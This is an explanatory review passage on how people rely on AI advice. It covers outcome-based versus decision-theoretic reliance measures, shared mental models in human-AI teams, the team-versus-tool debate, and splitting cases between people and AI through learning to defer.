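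Researchers have not settled on one set of terms. When a person starts with a wrong answer and accepts the AI's right one, one approach calls this "correct AI reliance" and another calls it "beneficial over-reliance". According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, little work has examined whether the competing approaches are valid across different fields.

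### The problem of hindsight

The main objection to counting cases is that people have to decide before they know whether the AI is right. Fok and Weld ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment goes badly. They also imagine two identical loan applications. The AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, and the loan officer agrees, but one of them defaults. By the usual count, the officer relied on the AI appropriately for the borrower who repaid and over-relied on it for the one who defaulted, although nobody could have told the two applications apart.

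Fok and Weld call this kind of scoring outcome-graded. They prefer to grade the strategy, so that reliance is appropriate if the person follows whichever of the two, human or AI, is more likely to be right, given what the person can know at the time. If someone is right 60% of the time and their AI is right 99.999% of the time, they should follow the AI when unsure, and doing so is still appropriate in the rare cases where the AI is wrong.

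Outcome counts can also suggest the wrong remedy. The deferential person in the table would have got 800 cases right instead of 780 if they had followed the AI every time. But they over-relied on it 100 times and under-relied on it only 20 times, which suggests that they should follow it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same contradiction in published experiments. Teams did worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance, but most of their errors came from accepting its wrong advice.

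Their solution is to compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, first answer and AI advice, and who knows how often the person and the AI are each right in similar cases. The ideal decision-maker does not know the right answer, so she follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

Suppose the cases in the running example are photographs, and the 300 disagreements are about 200 sharp photographs and 100 blurred ones. Sharpness is a clue that the earlier model of shared evidence did not include. The AI is right in 170 of the 200 disagreements about sharp photographs, but in only 30 of the 100 about blurred ones.

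The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on sharp photographs and the person on blurred ones. She gets 170 of the disagreements right on sharp photographs and 70 on blurred ones, which brings her total to 840. Counting outcomes would classify 30 of her decisions as over-reliance on the AI and 30 as under-reliance, although she made the best choice available every time.

The middling person got 780, which is 60 fewer. Guo and colleagues split this loss into two parts by asking how well an ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the person did. The middling person followed it in 160 of the 300 disagreements: 120 times when it was right and 40 times when it was wrong. With the same allowance, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on 160 sharp photographs and the person on everything else, and her total would be about 812. The loss then divides as follows:

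- **Reliance loss:** 840 − 812 = 28 cases, lost because the person followed the AI too seldom.
- **Discrimination loss:** 812 − 780 = 32 cases, lost because the person followed it on the wrong photographs.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the ideal decision-maker's gain over the better partner alone, which is 40 cases here, giving 0.7 and 0.8. This makes experiments comparable and stops evaluators from exaggerating the importance of small stakes. If both partners were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, it would not matter how often the person followed the AI, and the reliance loss would be zero.

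The researchers reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. They had suspected that explanations did not help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling participants to be more sceptical would have done little good.

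In another of the three experiments, which used hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants as well, so better reliance could not have produced much complementarity. Participants who learned how accurate the AI was had a smaller discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of the words that influenced it.

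In the last experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. This complicates the use of Schemmer and colleagues' measures, which require people to answer first, because answering first seems to change how people rely on the AI.

The ideal decision-maker's performance is harder to calculate in practice than in an example with two types of photograph. If every case is a unique text, the evaluator has no repeated cases from which to estimate how often the AI is right. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated the experiment's data as the whole truth, which can let the ideal decision-maker know each answer in advance. They acknowledge that this makes the benchmark too high. It also brings back some of the hindsight that the method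 was meant to remove. They then grouped similar cases to get a more cautious benchmark, and report that it confirmed their conclusions. The size of a discrimination loss still depends on how finely the evaluator divides the cases.

### Information that experiments leave out

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if the participant had enough information to work out a better one. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their test applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment, and only 7 did so in every version.

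One illustration is an imaginary study in which 500 people decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late, and the participants learn that it is right 80% of the time. Those who also see explanations follow its wrong predictions more often. The researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance, even though they never told the participants how often flights are late.

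This omission can change what a sensible person should do. Suppose the AI correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. Its predictions of delay are right 80% of the time if half of all flights are late, but only 31% of the time if one in ten is late, because most of the flights it flags are then punctual. Participants in the imaginary study also see a confidence score, but they cannot tell whether it applies to the particular prediction they are judging. They have to guess, and the researchers then mistake bad guesses for bad reasoning.

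When participants have enough information, Hullman and colleagues can describe where they go wrong. A participant in the flight study might start with a false belief about how common delays are, misread the display, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or reach the right conclusion and then make a choice that does not fit the stakes. Better training might fix the false belief, while a clearer display might prevent the misreading. Researchers cannot tell these errors apart if the experiment leaves out information that participants need.

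Schemmer and colleagues' experiment seems open to the same criticism, though it came after the period that Hullman and colleagues examined. Participants did not learn how accurate the AI was. They had two practice reviews with feedback, then 16 without it. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on only half of them. On their own, participants who saw no highlighted words were right on 55.5% of the reviews. Sticking to their own answers was therefore slightly better than following the AI on these reviews, yet the researchers described the result as severe under-reliance.

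Hullman and colleagues accept some findings from such experiments. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI and the assisted group is more accurate, the AI improved their decisions, whatever they knew. The objection applies only to the further claim that people used the AI badly. It may also apply outside the laboratory. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually doesn't know how often it is right about rashes, so a wrong decision may reflect missing information more than poor judgement.

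### How the AI's behaviour changes reliance

The most direct way to give people this information is for the AI to state its confidence. This works only if the confidence is accurate and readers respond to it correctly. A Google DeepMind study shows that accurate confidence is not enough. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI that searched the web to check sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. These scores matched its actual accuracy fairly well.

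The researchers then tested ten ways of helping people check the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority verdict of people working without help was right on 71.3%. When the display included the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. When it showed only search results and quoted evidence, it helped people where the AI was right and did not hurt them where the AI was wrong. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the confidence score, because the verdict and explanation were also removed. But it does show that people can rely too much on an AI even when it displays low confidence and that low confidence is justified.

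One response is to use the confidence score without asking anyone to interpret it. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict on sentences where its confidence was high and sent the rest to people, who saw only the evidence. This method got 91.3% of all sentences right, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, as people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping them, and the displays that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate.

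Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that people tend to believe long written explanations that seem plausible, without closely checking their accuracy or logic. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined verdict and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down. However, the effect on following advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the increase is not clear evidence of better judgement. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score, even if they understand no more than before.

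The type of explanation matters too. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people took more of the AI's good advice (higher relative AI reliance) when explanations gave examples than when they listed the features the AI had used. But people who saw examples also gave up more of their own right answers (lower relative self-reliance) than people who saw no explanation. The estimates were imprecise, with the fall in self-reliance somewhere between 1 and 25%.

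Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation helps with a decision only if it lets the person check the answer. For example, if an AI says a maze has a way out and draws the route, a person can check that the line crosses no walls much faster than they could solve the maze. Highlighting the words that made an AI classify a film review as positive does not help in the same way, because the person still has to read the review and decide. In their survey of 29 experimental tasks, explanations allowed this kind of checking in five, and only in those five did explanations clearly help the person and AI together do better than either alone.

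*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes this rule, though it agrees that there is little evidence that explanations improve decisions. An explanation can be useful without revealing the answer if it correlates with whether the AI is right. For instance, a radiologist might learn that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights something outside the lung. This seems correct in principle, but the radiologist must have seen enough cases to learn the pattern. An explanation adds nothing for Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker, because it contains only information already in the case and the AI's answer. Real people benefit when it saves them the work of finding that information.

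Showing evidence and showing an argument may therefore have different effects, even when both support the same answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more reported relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and people who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to look at the evidence. But the finding fits the results of Jain and colleagues, who controlled what people saw.

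An AI can also gain trust by agreeing with its user. Amin, Yin and Khanna based their model of trust on this tendency, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Agreement is a particular problem for measuring reliance, because the measure used by Schemmer and colleagues excludes every case in which the person and the AI start with the same answer.

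Suppose the AI in the running example became more agreeable and repeated the person's mistake in 100 of the 200 cases where it used to correct them. If the middling person still took 60% of the remaining good advice and kept 60 of their 100 right answers, both measures would stay at 60%, but the team would get 720 cases right instead of 780.

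## The view that an AI is a team member, and the objection that it is a tool

Counting accepted and rejected advice suits work in which the AI gives an answer and the person accepts or rejects it, but much joint work doesn't follow this pattern. Two people carrying a wardrobe down a staircase each need to know when the other is about to turn, or they may hit the wall, however strong they both are. Researchers who think of an AI as a team member believe that human-AI teams often fail in the same way, because the partners cannot predict each other. They see the lack of shared understanding as the central problem.

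This view draws on research on human teams, such as military units and submarine crews. According to the National Academies report, a team's performance is more than the sum of its members' performances, and members who understand the work and one another in similar ways can anticipate what a colleague will need.

A mental model is a person's understanding of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. Team members have a shared mental model if their understandings of the task and of one another are compatible. Their model of the task covers goals, procedures, equipment and likely problems. Their model of the team covers who does what, who knows what, and how each member tends to behave. An anaesthetist needs to know when the surgeon is about to start the part of the operation that causes the most bleeding, but not how to stitch a wound. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues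 (2026) argue in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that partners can know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand their differences well enough to coordinate.

They also trace the view's requirements for an AI to two earlier works. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) wanted people and machines to keep common ground and be able to predict and redirect each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) named three requirements: observability, predictability and directability. An agent could write excellent code without meeting any of the three. A coding agent is observable if the developer can see which files it is changing and how far it has got. It is predictable if she can tell in advance that it will run the tests before it deletes anything. It is directable if she can stop it halfway and give it a different task or approach. The requirements apply in both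 directions, so the agent also needs some way to detect that she has already fixed one of the files by hand.

### Measuring shared understanding

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, says it is unclear how to quantify shared mental models when a team member is an AI. Researchers mostly adapt methods used for human teams.

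One method is to compare descriptions of the work that members give separately. Members might draw concept maps, which link the parts of a task that affect each other, or rate how closely each pair of parts is related. If two nurses each draw ten links and six appear on both maps, they share six of 14 different links, or 43%. A high score shows agreement, but members may agree on a mistake. The map a language model produces on request may also have little to do with how it behaves during the task.

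Questionnaires are quicker. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) gave an established survey of shared mental models to teams of three or four people who solved problems with a voice assistant. Surveys like this record members' beliefs about their team's understanding, and people can be sure they agree when they don't.

Another method is to pause the task and ask people what is happening. This measures situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on, what it means and what may happen next. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) had 60 people fly a simulated reconnaissance aircraft alongside one flown by an AI. They paused the simulation every minute to ask where both aircraft were and how much damage each could still take. Each participant answered 48 such questions.

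A person and an AI can also share awareness. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked participants to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. At two checkpoints, participants made a judgement before seeing the AI's, and the researchers treated agreement between the two as shared awareness. Participants who first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry made better judgements and were better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

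The method has a weakness, though. The AI's verdict on the conditions for landing was always right, so any participant who agreed with it was also right. But in half of the study, the AI's advice on the flight path was right only 60% of the time, so a participant who agreed with that advice might have been wrong too.

Researchers can also code what team members say to each other. Riedl and colleagues tracked whether members talked about the same topics at the same time, and how often they used pronouns, which earlier research links to cohesion. In another of their experiments, people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which had instructions to be either empathetic or formal. These people later used ChatGPT's wording in face-to-face conversations with another person. Colleagues who use the same AI may therefore start to sound alike without understanding each other any better,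 which could make this method misleading.

Lindley and colleagues cite a finer coding scheme for mismatched beliefs, by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), which distinguishes unsupported beliefs, false beliefs, contradictions and omissions. Someone still has to judge whether a mismatch matters. For example, two colleagues who disagree about why a meeting moved to Thursday can both arrive on time.

The most checkable method is to ask the person to predict what the AI will do, or when it will be wrong. Suppose that the person in the running example goes through the 1,000 cases and flags 100 in which they expect the AI to make a mistake. They are right about 50 of them:

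| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| **Not flagged** | 150 | 750 | 900 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The person flagged 50 of the AI's 200 errors, a hit rate of 25%, and 50 of its 800 right answers, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Someone who flagged 100 cases at random would score about 10% on both, so this person knows something about where the AI fails.

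The share of correct predictions would not show this knowledge. The person predicted 800 cases correctly, the 50 errors they flagged and the 750 right answers they did not flag, but someone who never flagged anything would also have predicted 800 correctly.

The value of the knowledge depends on how the team uses it. Because these are yes-or-no cases, the person could reverse the AI's answer whenever they expected a mistake. That would correct 50 errors and create 50 new ones, so the team would still get 800 right. If they instead sent the 100 flagged cases to a specialist who was always right, the total would rise to 850. An evaluator who looked only at results would give the same person's understanding no credit in the first arrangement and substantial credit in the second.

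### Learning where an AI fails

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiments on predicting an AI's mistakes. It defines an AI's error boundary as the line between the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong, and examines what makes that boundary easy to learn.

Online workers played a game in which objects moved along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin labeled each one as defective or not. The workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button to get the correct answer and earn nothing. Accepting paid only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right, so to earn money workers had to work out when it erred.

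One worker's record shows how this learning went. Marvin was always wrong about small circles. The worker first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to overrule it on those too, made a mistake on another red one, and only then realised that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her wrong decisions before about the 45th object.

Workers did better when one rule, such as "red and square", described Marvin's errors than when there were two, and worse when the objects had more features to track. It mattered most that Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the rule. Workers then eventually learned what to do, even if Marvin sometimes got those objects right. When Marvin was instead wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half.

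The payments may partly explain that last result. When Marvin's errors were scattered everywhere, accepting its answer on an object that did not fit the rule earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4, so workers had less reason to learn the pattern. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

If the finding holds outside the game, a slightly less accurate AI with simple, consistent failures could be a better partner than a more accurate one whose mistakes have no visible pattern. It also means that improving an AI can make a team perform worse. This happened in a related experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where an update made the AI more accurate but introduced errors where users had learned to trust the old version.

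Suppose, for example, that an AI classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and its 200 mistakes are exactly the 200 photographs taken at night. Its user knows this, so she judges those herself and gets 140 right, which brings the team's total to 940. An update raises the AI's score to 850, but its 150 mistakes are now all among the daytime photographs. If the user still judges the night photographs herself and relies on the AI for the rest, the team gets 650 daytime and 140 night photographs right, a total of 790. A test of the AI alone would show a gain of 5 percentage points, even though the team's accuracy fell by 15.

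The researchers propose measuring an update's backward compatibility, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right. Here it is 650 of 800, or 81%. The measure can be used to spot trouble before anyone has used the update, but not to predict how long users will take to adjust.

People also start with expectations about their partners. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how many a partner had got right. Without feedback, workers estimated that an AI had scored 3.0 points more than they had, and another person 0.8 points more. Feedback changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets. But even after 16 sets, people with a strong AI partner rated it about 0.6 points higher than others rated an equally strong human partner.

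People also expected the AI's performance to vary less across kinds of questions. This may matter more than their overestimate of its overall performance, since someone who expects an AI to be equally good at everything has little reason to look for the topics where it fails. The experiment dates from January 2023, and a current AI would probably match the higher estimate on trivia.

Bowers and colleagues used their aircraft game to test a seemingly obvious remedy, telling people about the AI in advance. One group read a six-page description of the AI, another practised with it, and a third did neither. The AI's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to give it the dangerous job of identifying weapons. The first two groups did so sooner than the third.

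Preparation changed how people worked with the AI but did little for their scores. On a three-question quiz about what the AI would do next, the groups averaged 1.85, 1.84 and 1.50, a difference that could be due to chance. A quiz this short, with about 20 people in each group, could easily miss a real gain in understanding. The game scores are stronger evidence that preparation made little difference. They were nearly the same, at 1,287, 1,295 and 1,275. The unprepared group worked out much the same strategy in later rounds, and many of those who had read the description stuck to a cautious version of it that ruled out the highest scores.

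Evidence on this question is still thin. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error.

### What it means for an AI to understand its partner

In all these experiments the person learns about the AI, but for a mental model to be shared, the AI should also learn about the person. It is not obvious what this means for a computer. The AI in the Mars experiment was a fixed script of prepared answers, yet the method still measured how much awareness it "shared" with the participants.

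When Lindley and colleagues say that an agent understands part of the work, they mean only that it maintains certain representations and acts on them, so they avoid the question of whether an AI really comprehends anything. Some earlier designers built such representations by hand. Scheutz and colleagues (2017), for instance, gave robots explicit records of the team's goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs, which an evaluator could check line by line.

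With a language model, an evaluator has to rely more on behaviour. The evaluator can reverse the prediction test and ask the AI which cases the person will get wrong. They can also check whether the AI adjusts when the person's knowledge changes, for example by no longer explaining a term once the person has used it correctly. An AI that passed such tests would be a more predictable partner, whether or not it has a mind.

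People keep their mental models compatible through grounding, which means using questions, acknowledgements and repairs to check that they understand each other. If someone says "Let's meet on Friday" and a friend replies "This Friday?", the friend is grounding. Lindley and colleagues cite Shaikh and colleagues (2024), who had language models write the next turn in existing conversations. The models did less grounding than people, and seemed to write as if common ground already existed. More recent work cited by Lindley and colleagues found that language models can fail to ask clarifying questions. The models may also clear up an ambiguous word while missing a deeper disagreement about the task.

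This matters for the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, where many of the misread requests left out something important. A human colleague might have asked about it, but the developers could also have checked, and research that Lindley and colleagues cite suggests that people seldom give AI systems useful feedback.

The number of questions an AI asks is a rough measure of grounding, but a higher number is not always better, because repeated requests to confirm trivial details are exhausting. Lindley and colleagues suggest that an AI ask when the answer would change what happens next, so an evaluator might count the times work had to be redone because the AI did not ask.

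### When understanding changes and documents stay the same

Many teams now write their goals and plans in shared files so that AI agents can read them, but this does not necessarily help. In a study cited by Lindley and colleagues, files of background instructions made coding agents more expensive to run and did not generally make them more successful.

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft argue in their November 2026 paper that a file can stay the same while its relevance to the work changes. They use the term coordination continuity for the extent to which collaborators keep a workable basis for acting together as the work goes on, and illustrate it with three cases.

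In one, a scientific team had an AI agent ask its members structured questions before starting an analysis. One question drew three different answers from three people, revealing a disagreement nobody had noticed. The team settled such points by talking, but much of what they said was never recorded in the files the agent used. Colleagues who took over the analysis could see what the agent had done but not why.

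In another case, members of a machine-learning team relied on regular meetings to stay aligned. Between meetings, they believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas about priorities and what would count as success. Agents made this worse by producing more work than any one person could follow.

The last case is the researchers' own shared workspace, which held written goals, specifications and 186 meeting transcripts. Their agents consulted the goals first, but the team's thinking often changed in meetings and nobody updated the written goals.

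The paper describes a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, drifts apart and has to rebuild it. Not all drift needs repair, but it is dangerous at what the researchers call consequential moments, when an action depends on a document that may be out of date and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo. For example, if an agent is about to send customers a price list that a manager approved in March, someone should first check that the prices are still right.

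The researchers describe their three cases as illustrative. The cases come from small groups of knowledge workers, including the researchers' own, and nobody has yet tested whether teams with better continuity get better results. But if the account is right, evaluators need to measure shared understanding more than once. At each handover, they could ask people and agents separately which goals still apply, and see whether their answers diverge over time.

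### The case for calling it a tool

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe people and AI as a team. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reviews the dispute and names the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman as the leading advocate of treating AI as a tool. Shneiderman argues that calling an AI a teammate obscures people's unique creativity and responsibility, and encourages designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do differently. He adds that users may end up deceived or disappointed. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances".

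Sarkar (2023) makes a similar point about the word "collaboration". We do not say that a carpenter collaborates with a hammer. If an AI is a tool, the credit and the blame belong to the person using it.

Shneiderman rejects the idea of a single scale on which more automation means less human control, and usually wants high levels of both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer decides what to photograph and when. Shneiderman and Mica Endsley summarise the user's role as "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution".

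Advocates of the tool view judge a system by control, predictability and clear responsibility. To assess control, an evaluator would ask whether the user could see an action before it happened, stop it and reverse it. The evaluator could measure predictability as the share of actions that matched the preview. To assess responsibility, the evaluator would ask whether anyone could name the person who approved an action after it led to an error, and whether that person had enough time and information to refuse. None of these measures requires the AI to have a model of its user.

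The National Academies committee considered Shneiderman's argument and kept the word "team". It says an AI can have abilities that complement a person's and can act with some independence, so people have to coordinate with it. A soldier may depend on a helmet or a map, but neither has these properties. A teammate also doesn't have to be human or have equal authority. Search-and-rescue teams include dogs, for example, and nobody expects a dog to search as a person would.

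McCarthy reports a related criticism that advocates of the tool view confuse a teammate of humans with a human teammate. Critics of the tool view also complain that its standard examples, such as cameras and satellite navigation, involve much simpler work than the team view is meant to cover. However, the National Academies committee conceded in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of what an effective teammate needs, and defended the term partly as a target for designers.

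Supporters of the team and tool views both want an AI whose behaviour people can predict, and the committee notes general agreement that a human should be in charge. They differ most over what an AI should do without being asked. For example, a hospital system might detect that a nurse is overloaded and take over half of her alarms. Under the team view, this can count as the mutual support that good teammates give, if she would have wanted it. Under the tool view, it is a failure of control because she did not preview or approve it. An evaluator has to decide which judgment to adopt before choosing a metric.

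McCarthy describes a third position, which drops both labels and measures how well people and machines perform together as conditions get harder. He adopts this approach to measurement but still favours the teammate metaphor for design. He reasons that people have worked in teams for some 200,000 years, so a machine that joins them will need the same team skills. He also advises designers to expect users to see an AI as a teammate whichever metaphor the designers choose, because people readily attribute minds and intentions to machines. That tendency could support Shneiderman's worry, since calling the machine a teammate may mislead people further.

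### Five kinds of team under one name

Even researchers who accept the word "team" use it for very different things. When Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments in their review, they looked at how members depended on each other, whether their roles were interchangeable, who led and how they communicated. Five combinations covered 42 of the 54 experiments:

| Type of team | Experiments | Members | How they work | Roles | Leadership |
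|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI assistant** | 18 | 2 | One after the other | Different | One leader |
| **Ad hoc dependency** | 11 | 3 or more | All together | Different | Shared |
| **Ad hoc forced dependency** | 6 | 2 | Back and forth | Different | One leader |
| **Paired equanimity** | 4 | 2 | Back and forth | The same | Shared |
| **Group equanimity** | 3 | 3 or more | All together | The same | Shared |

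In a typical AI assistant experiment, an AI suggests what an image shows and a person makes the final decision. In one forced-dependency experiment, a person and an AI run a kitchen in a video game, and neither can finish a dish alone because each has access to only some of the equipment. "Equanimity" here means that the team members do the same job, as when a person and an AI play on the same side in a football game with cars.

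The first and fourth types both pair one person with one AI, but they have almost nothing else in common. Hughes and Habli therefore doubt that a lesson about sharing leadership in the car game would apply to someone checking an AI's image labels, because that task has no leadership to share.

They also find it hard to say what makes the AI in the largest group more than a tool, since the person could do the task alone and always has the last word. The standard definition of a human-AI team requires the AI to act as a teammate and to have abilities the human lacks. Applied strictly, this definition would exclude the assistant experiments and both kinds of equanimity, which together make up 25 of the 54.

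This is a problem for the team view, because Bansal and colleagues' evidence that people need to predict an AI's errors comes from an assembly-line game, and Hughes and Habli class experiments with that game as the assistant type. The finding is at least as useful for designing a predictable tool as for designing a teammate. The aircraft game, where both partners act at once and the person can redirect the AI, is closer to the collaboration the team view describes, but a better understanding of the AI did not raise scores in that game.

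The two experiments used different tasks, so they cannot show that the type of team caused the difference. The review cannot show it either, because it classifies how teams are organised and does not compare their results. One researcher also did all the classifying, using categories devised for human teams. A direct test would give people the same information about the same AI, change only how work passes between the people and the AI, and measure whether predicting the AI helps more in one arrangement than in another.

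## The view that the main question is who does which part of the work

Whether an AI is a teammate or a tool, someone has to decide what it does and what people do. Some researchers think this division matters most. In their view, human-AI teams do badly mainly because the wrong partner handles a case or subtask, and the remedy is to divide the work better.

Supporters of this view argue that people have trouble using advice from an AI. Someone who receives a recommendation has to judge the case, judge the AI and combine the two judgements, and experiments on reliance show that people often do this badly. If the AI decides some cases alone and the person decides the rest alone, nobody has to weigh advice, and the person spends no time on the cases the AI handles.

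Splitting cases between people and an AI can produce better decisions than giving people the AI's advice on every case, because people use advice imperfectly. Someone who used advice perfectly would do at least as well as any such split, since they could follow the AI on its cases and ignore it on the others. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system, which used the AI's confidence to split sentences between the AI and people, did better than the AI alone.

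### From fixed lists to levels of automation

Engineers call this problem function allocation. In 1951, a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air traffic control that listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, repeating routine work and calculating. A designer could use the list to decide whether to assign each job in a control room to a person or a machine.

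A fixed list goes out of date as machines improve. AI, for example, is now very good at recognising patterns. The list also offers only two choices for each job. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-step scale instead, which engineers call levels of automation. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. Around the middle, it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves. One step higher, it acts unless the person objects within a set time. At the top, it decides everything and ignores the person.

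In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They pointed out that one system can have different levels of automation for different stages. For example, a hospital system might collect and analyse test results without human help but leave the choice of treatment to a doctor.

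The main problem with high levels of automation is that supervisors with little to do lose track of events, yet have to take over if the automation fails. The National Academies report describes a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when nothing goes wrong but can make failures worse, because people have come to depend on it. Intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed, but generally not enough to solve this problem. An evaluation that includes only routine cases will therefore make high automation look better than it is.

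One response is to change the level of automation during the work. In adaptive automation the system decides when to change it, and in adaptable automation the person does. The few studies that compare the two generally favour adaptable automation, which lets people anticipate a change and prepare for it. But a person may be too busy to hand over a task when they most need help. An extreme case is a fighter pilot about to fly into the ground. The US Air Force has a system that takes the controls at that point, and the committee notes that this system has been credited with saving several lives.

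### Learning to defer

Computer scientists have applied the same question to single cases. In learning to defer, one model answers and another decides which cases go to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training both on one joint loss, a measure of the whole team's error that training tries to reduce:

L = average over all cases of [(1 − r(x)) · ℓ(h(x), y) + r(x) · ℓ(m, y)]

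Here x is a case, y is the right answer, h(x) is the AI's answer, m is the person's answer, and r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the AI handles it. In the simplest version, ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so L is the share of cases the team gets wrong. A designer who wants to save human time can add a small penalty for each case that goes to the person.

The loss is lowest when each case goes to whoever is more likely to get it right. An AI that hands the person every case it finds hard will not achieve this, because the person may find some of those cases even harder.

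Joint training also lets the answering model specialise. Its mistakes on cases that go to the person add nothing to the loss, so training can concentrate on the cases the model answers itself. For example, a model that identifies birds from recordings could become less accurate at telling apart two warblers that its user easily distinguishes, and more accurate at identifying owls.

There is a technical obstacle, because training works by small adjustments and a yes-or-no decision gives no hint about which small adjustment would help. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved this by treating "defer" as one more answer the model can give. If p(y) is the probability the model gives to the right answer and p(defer) is the probability it gives to deferring, the loss on each case is

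−log p(y) − [m = y] · log p(defer)

The bracket equals 1 if the person got the case right and 0 otherwise, so the model reduces its loss by giving probability to the right answer and, where the person was right, to deferring. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this smoother loss also gives the best split under the original loss.

Both methods learn from records of how a person answered past cases. If that person improves, gets tired or leaves, the split may no longer be a good one.

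### Splitting the thousand cases

In the running example, suppose the AI takes the 500 cases it is most confident about and gets 475 right. The person takes the other 500, without advice, and gets 375 right. Together they get 850 right, compared with 780 when the person judged every case with advice and 800 when the AI worked alone. The person also judges half as many cases as before.

Since the AI would get 800 of all 1,000 cases right and the person 700, these figures also determine how each would do on the other's half:

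| | AI would get right | Person would get right |
|---|---|---|
| **500 cases on which the AI is surest** | 475 | 325 |
| **Other 500 cases** | 325 | 375 |

The result depends on the AI's confidence being informative. If its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the AI would get about 400 of its 500 cases right and the person about 350 of theirs. Together they would get about 750 right, fewer than if the AI decided every case.

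The split's advantage over the AI alone also depends on the person doing better on cases that are hard for the AI (75%) than on cases that are easy for it (65%). This can happen if the two have different strengths, but a blurred scan or an ambiguous sentence may be hard for both. If the person got only 65% of the harder half right, the split would score the same as the AI alone. The total of 850 is higher than the best score in the earlier model of shared evidence, about 81%, because that model had no type of case that suited the person better.

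Finally, the example assumes that the split does not change the person's accuracy. Someone who sees only difficult cases might tire sooner or forget what an ordinary case looks like. They might also use the time they save to look more carefully.

### Delegation in a quiz tournament

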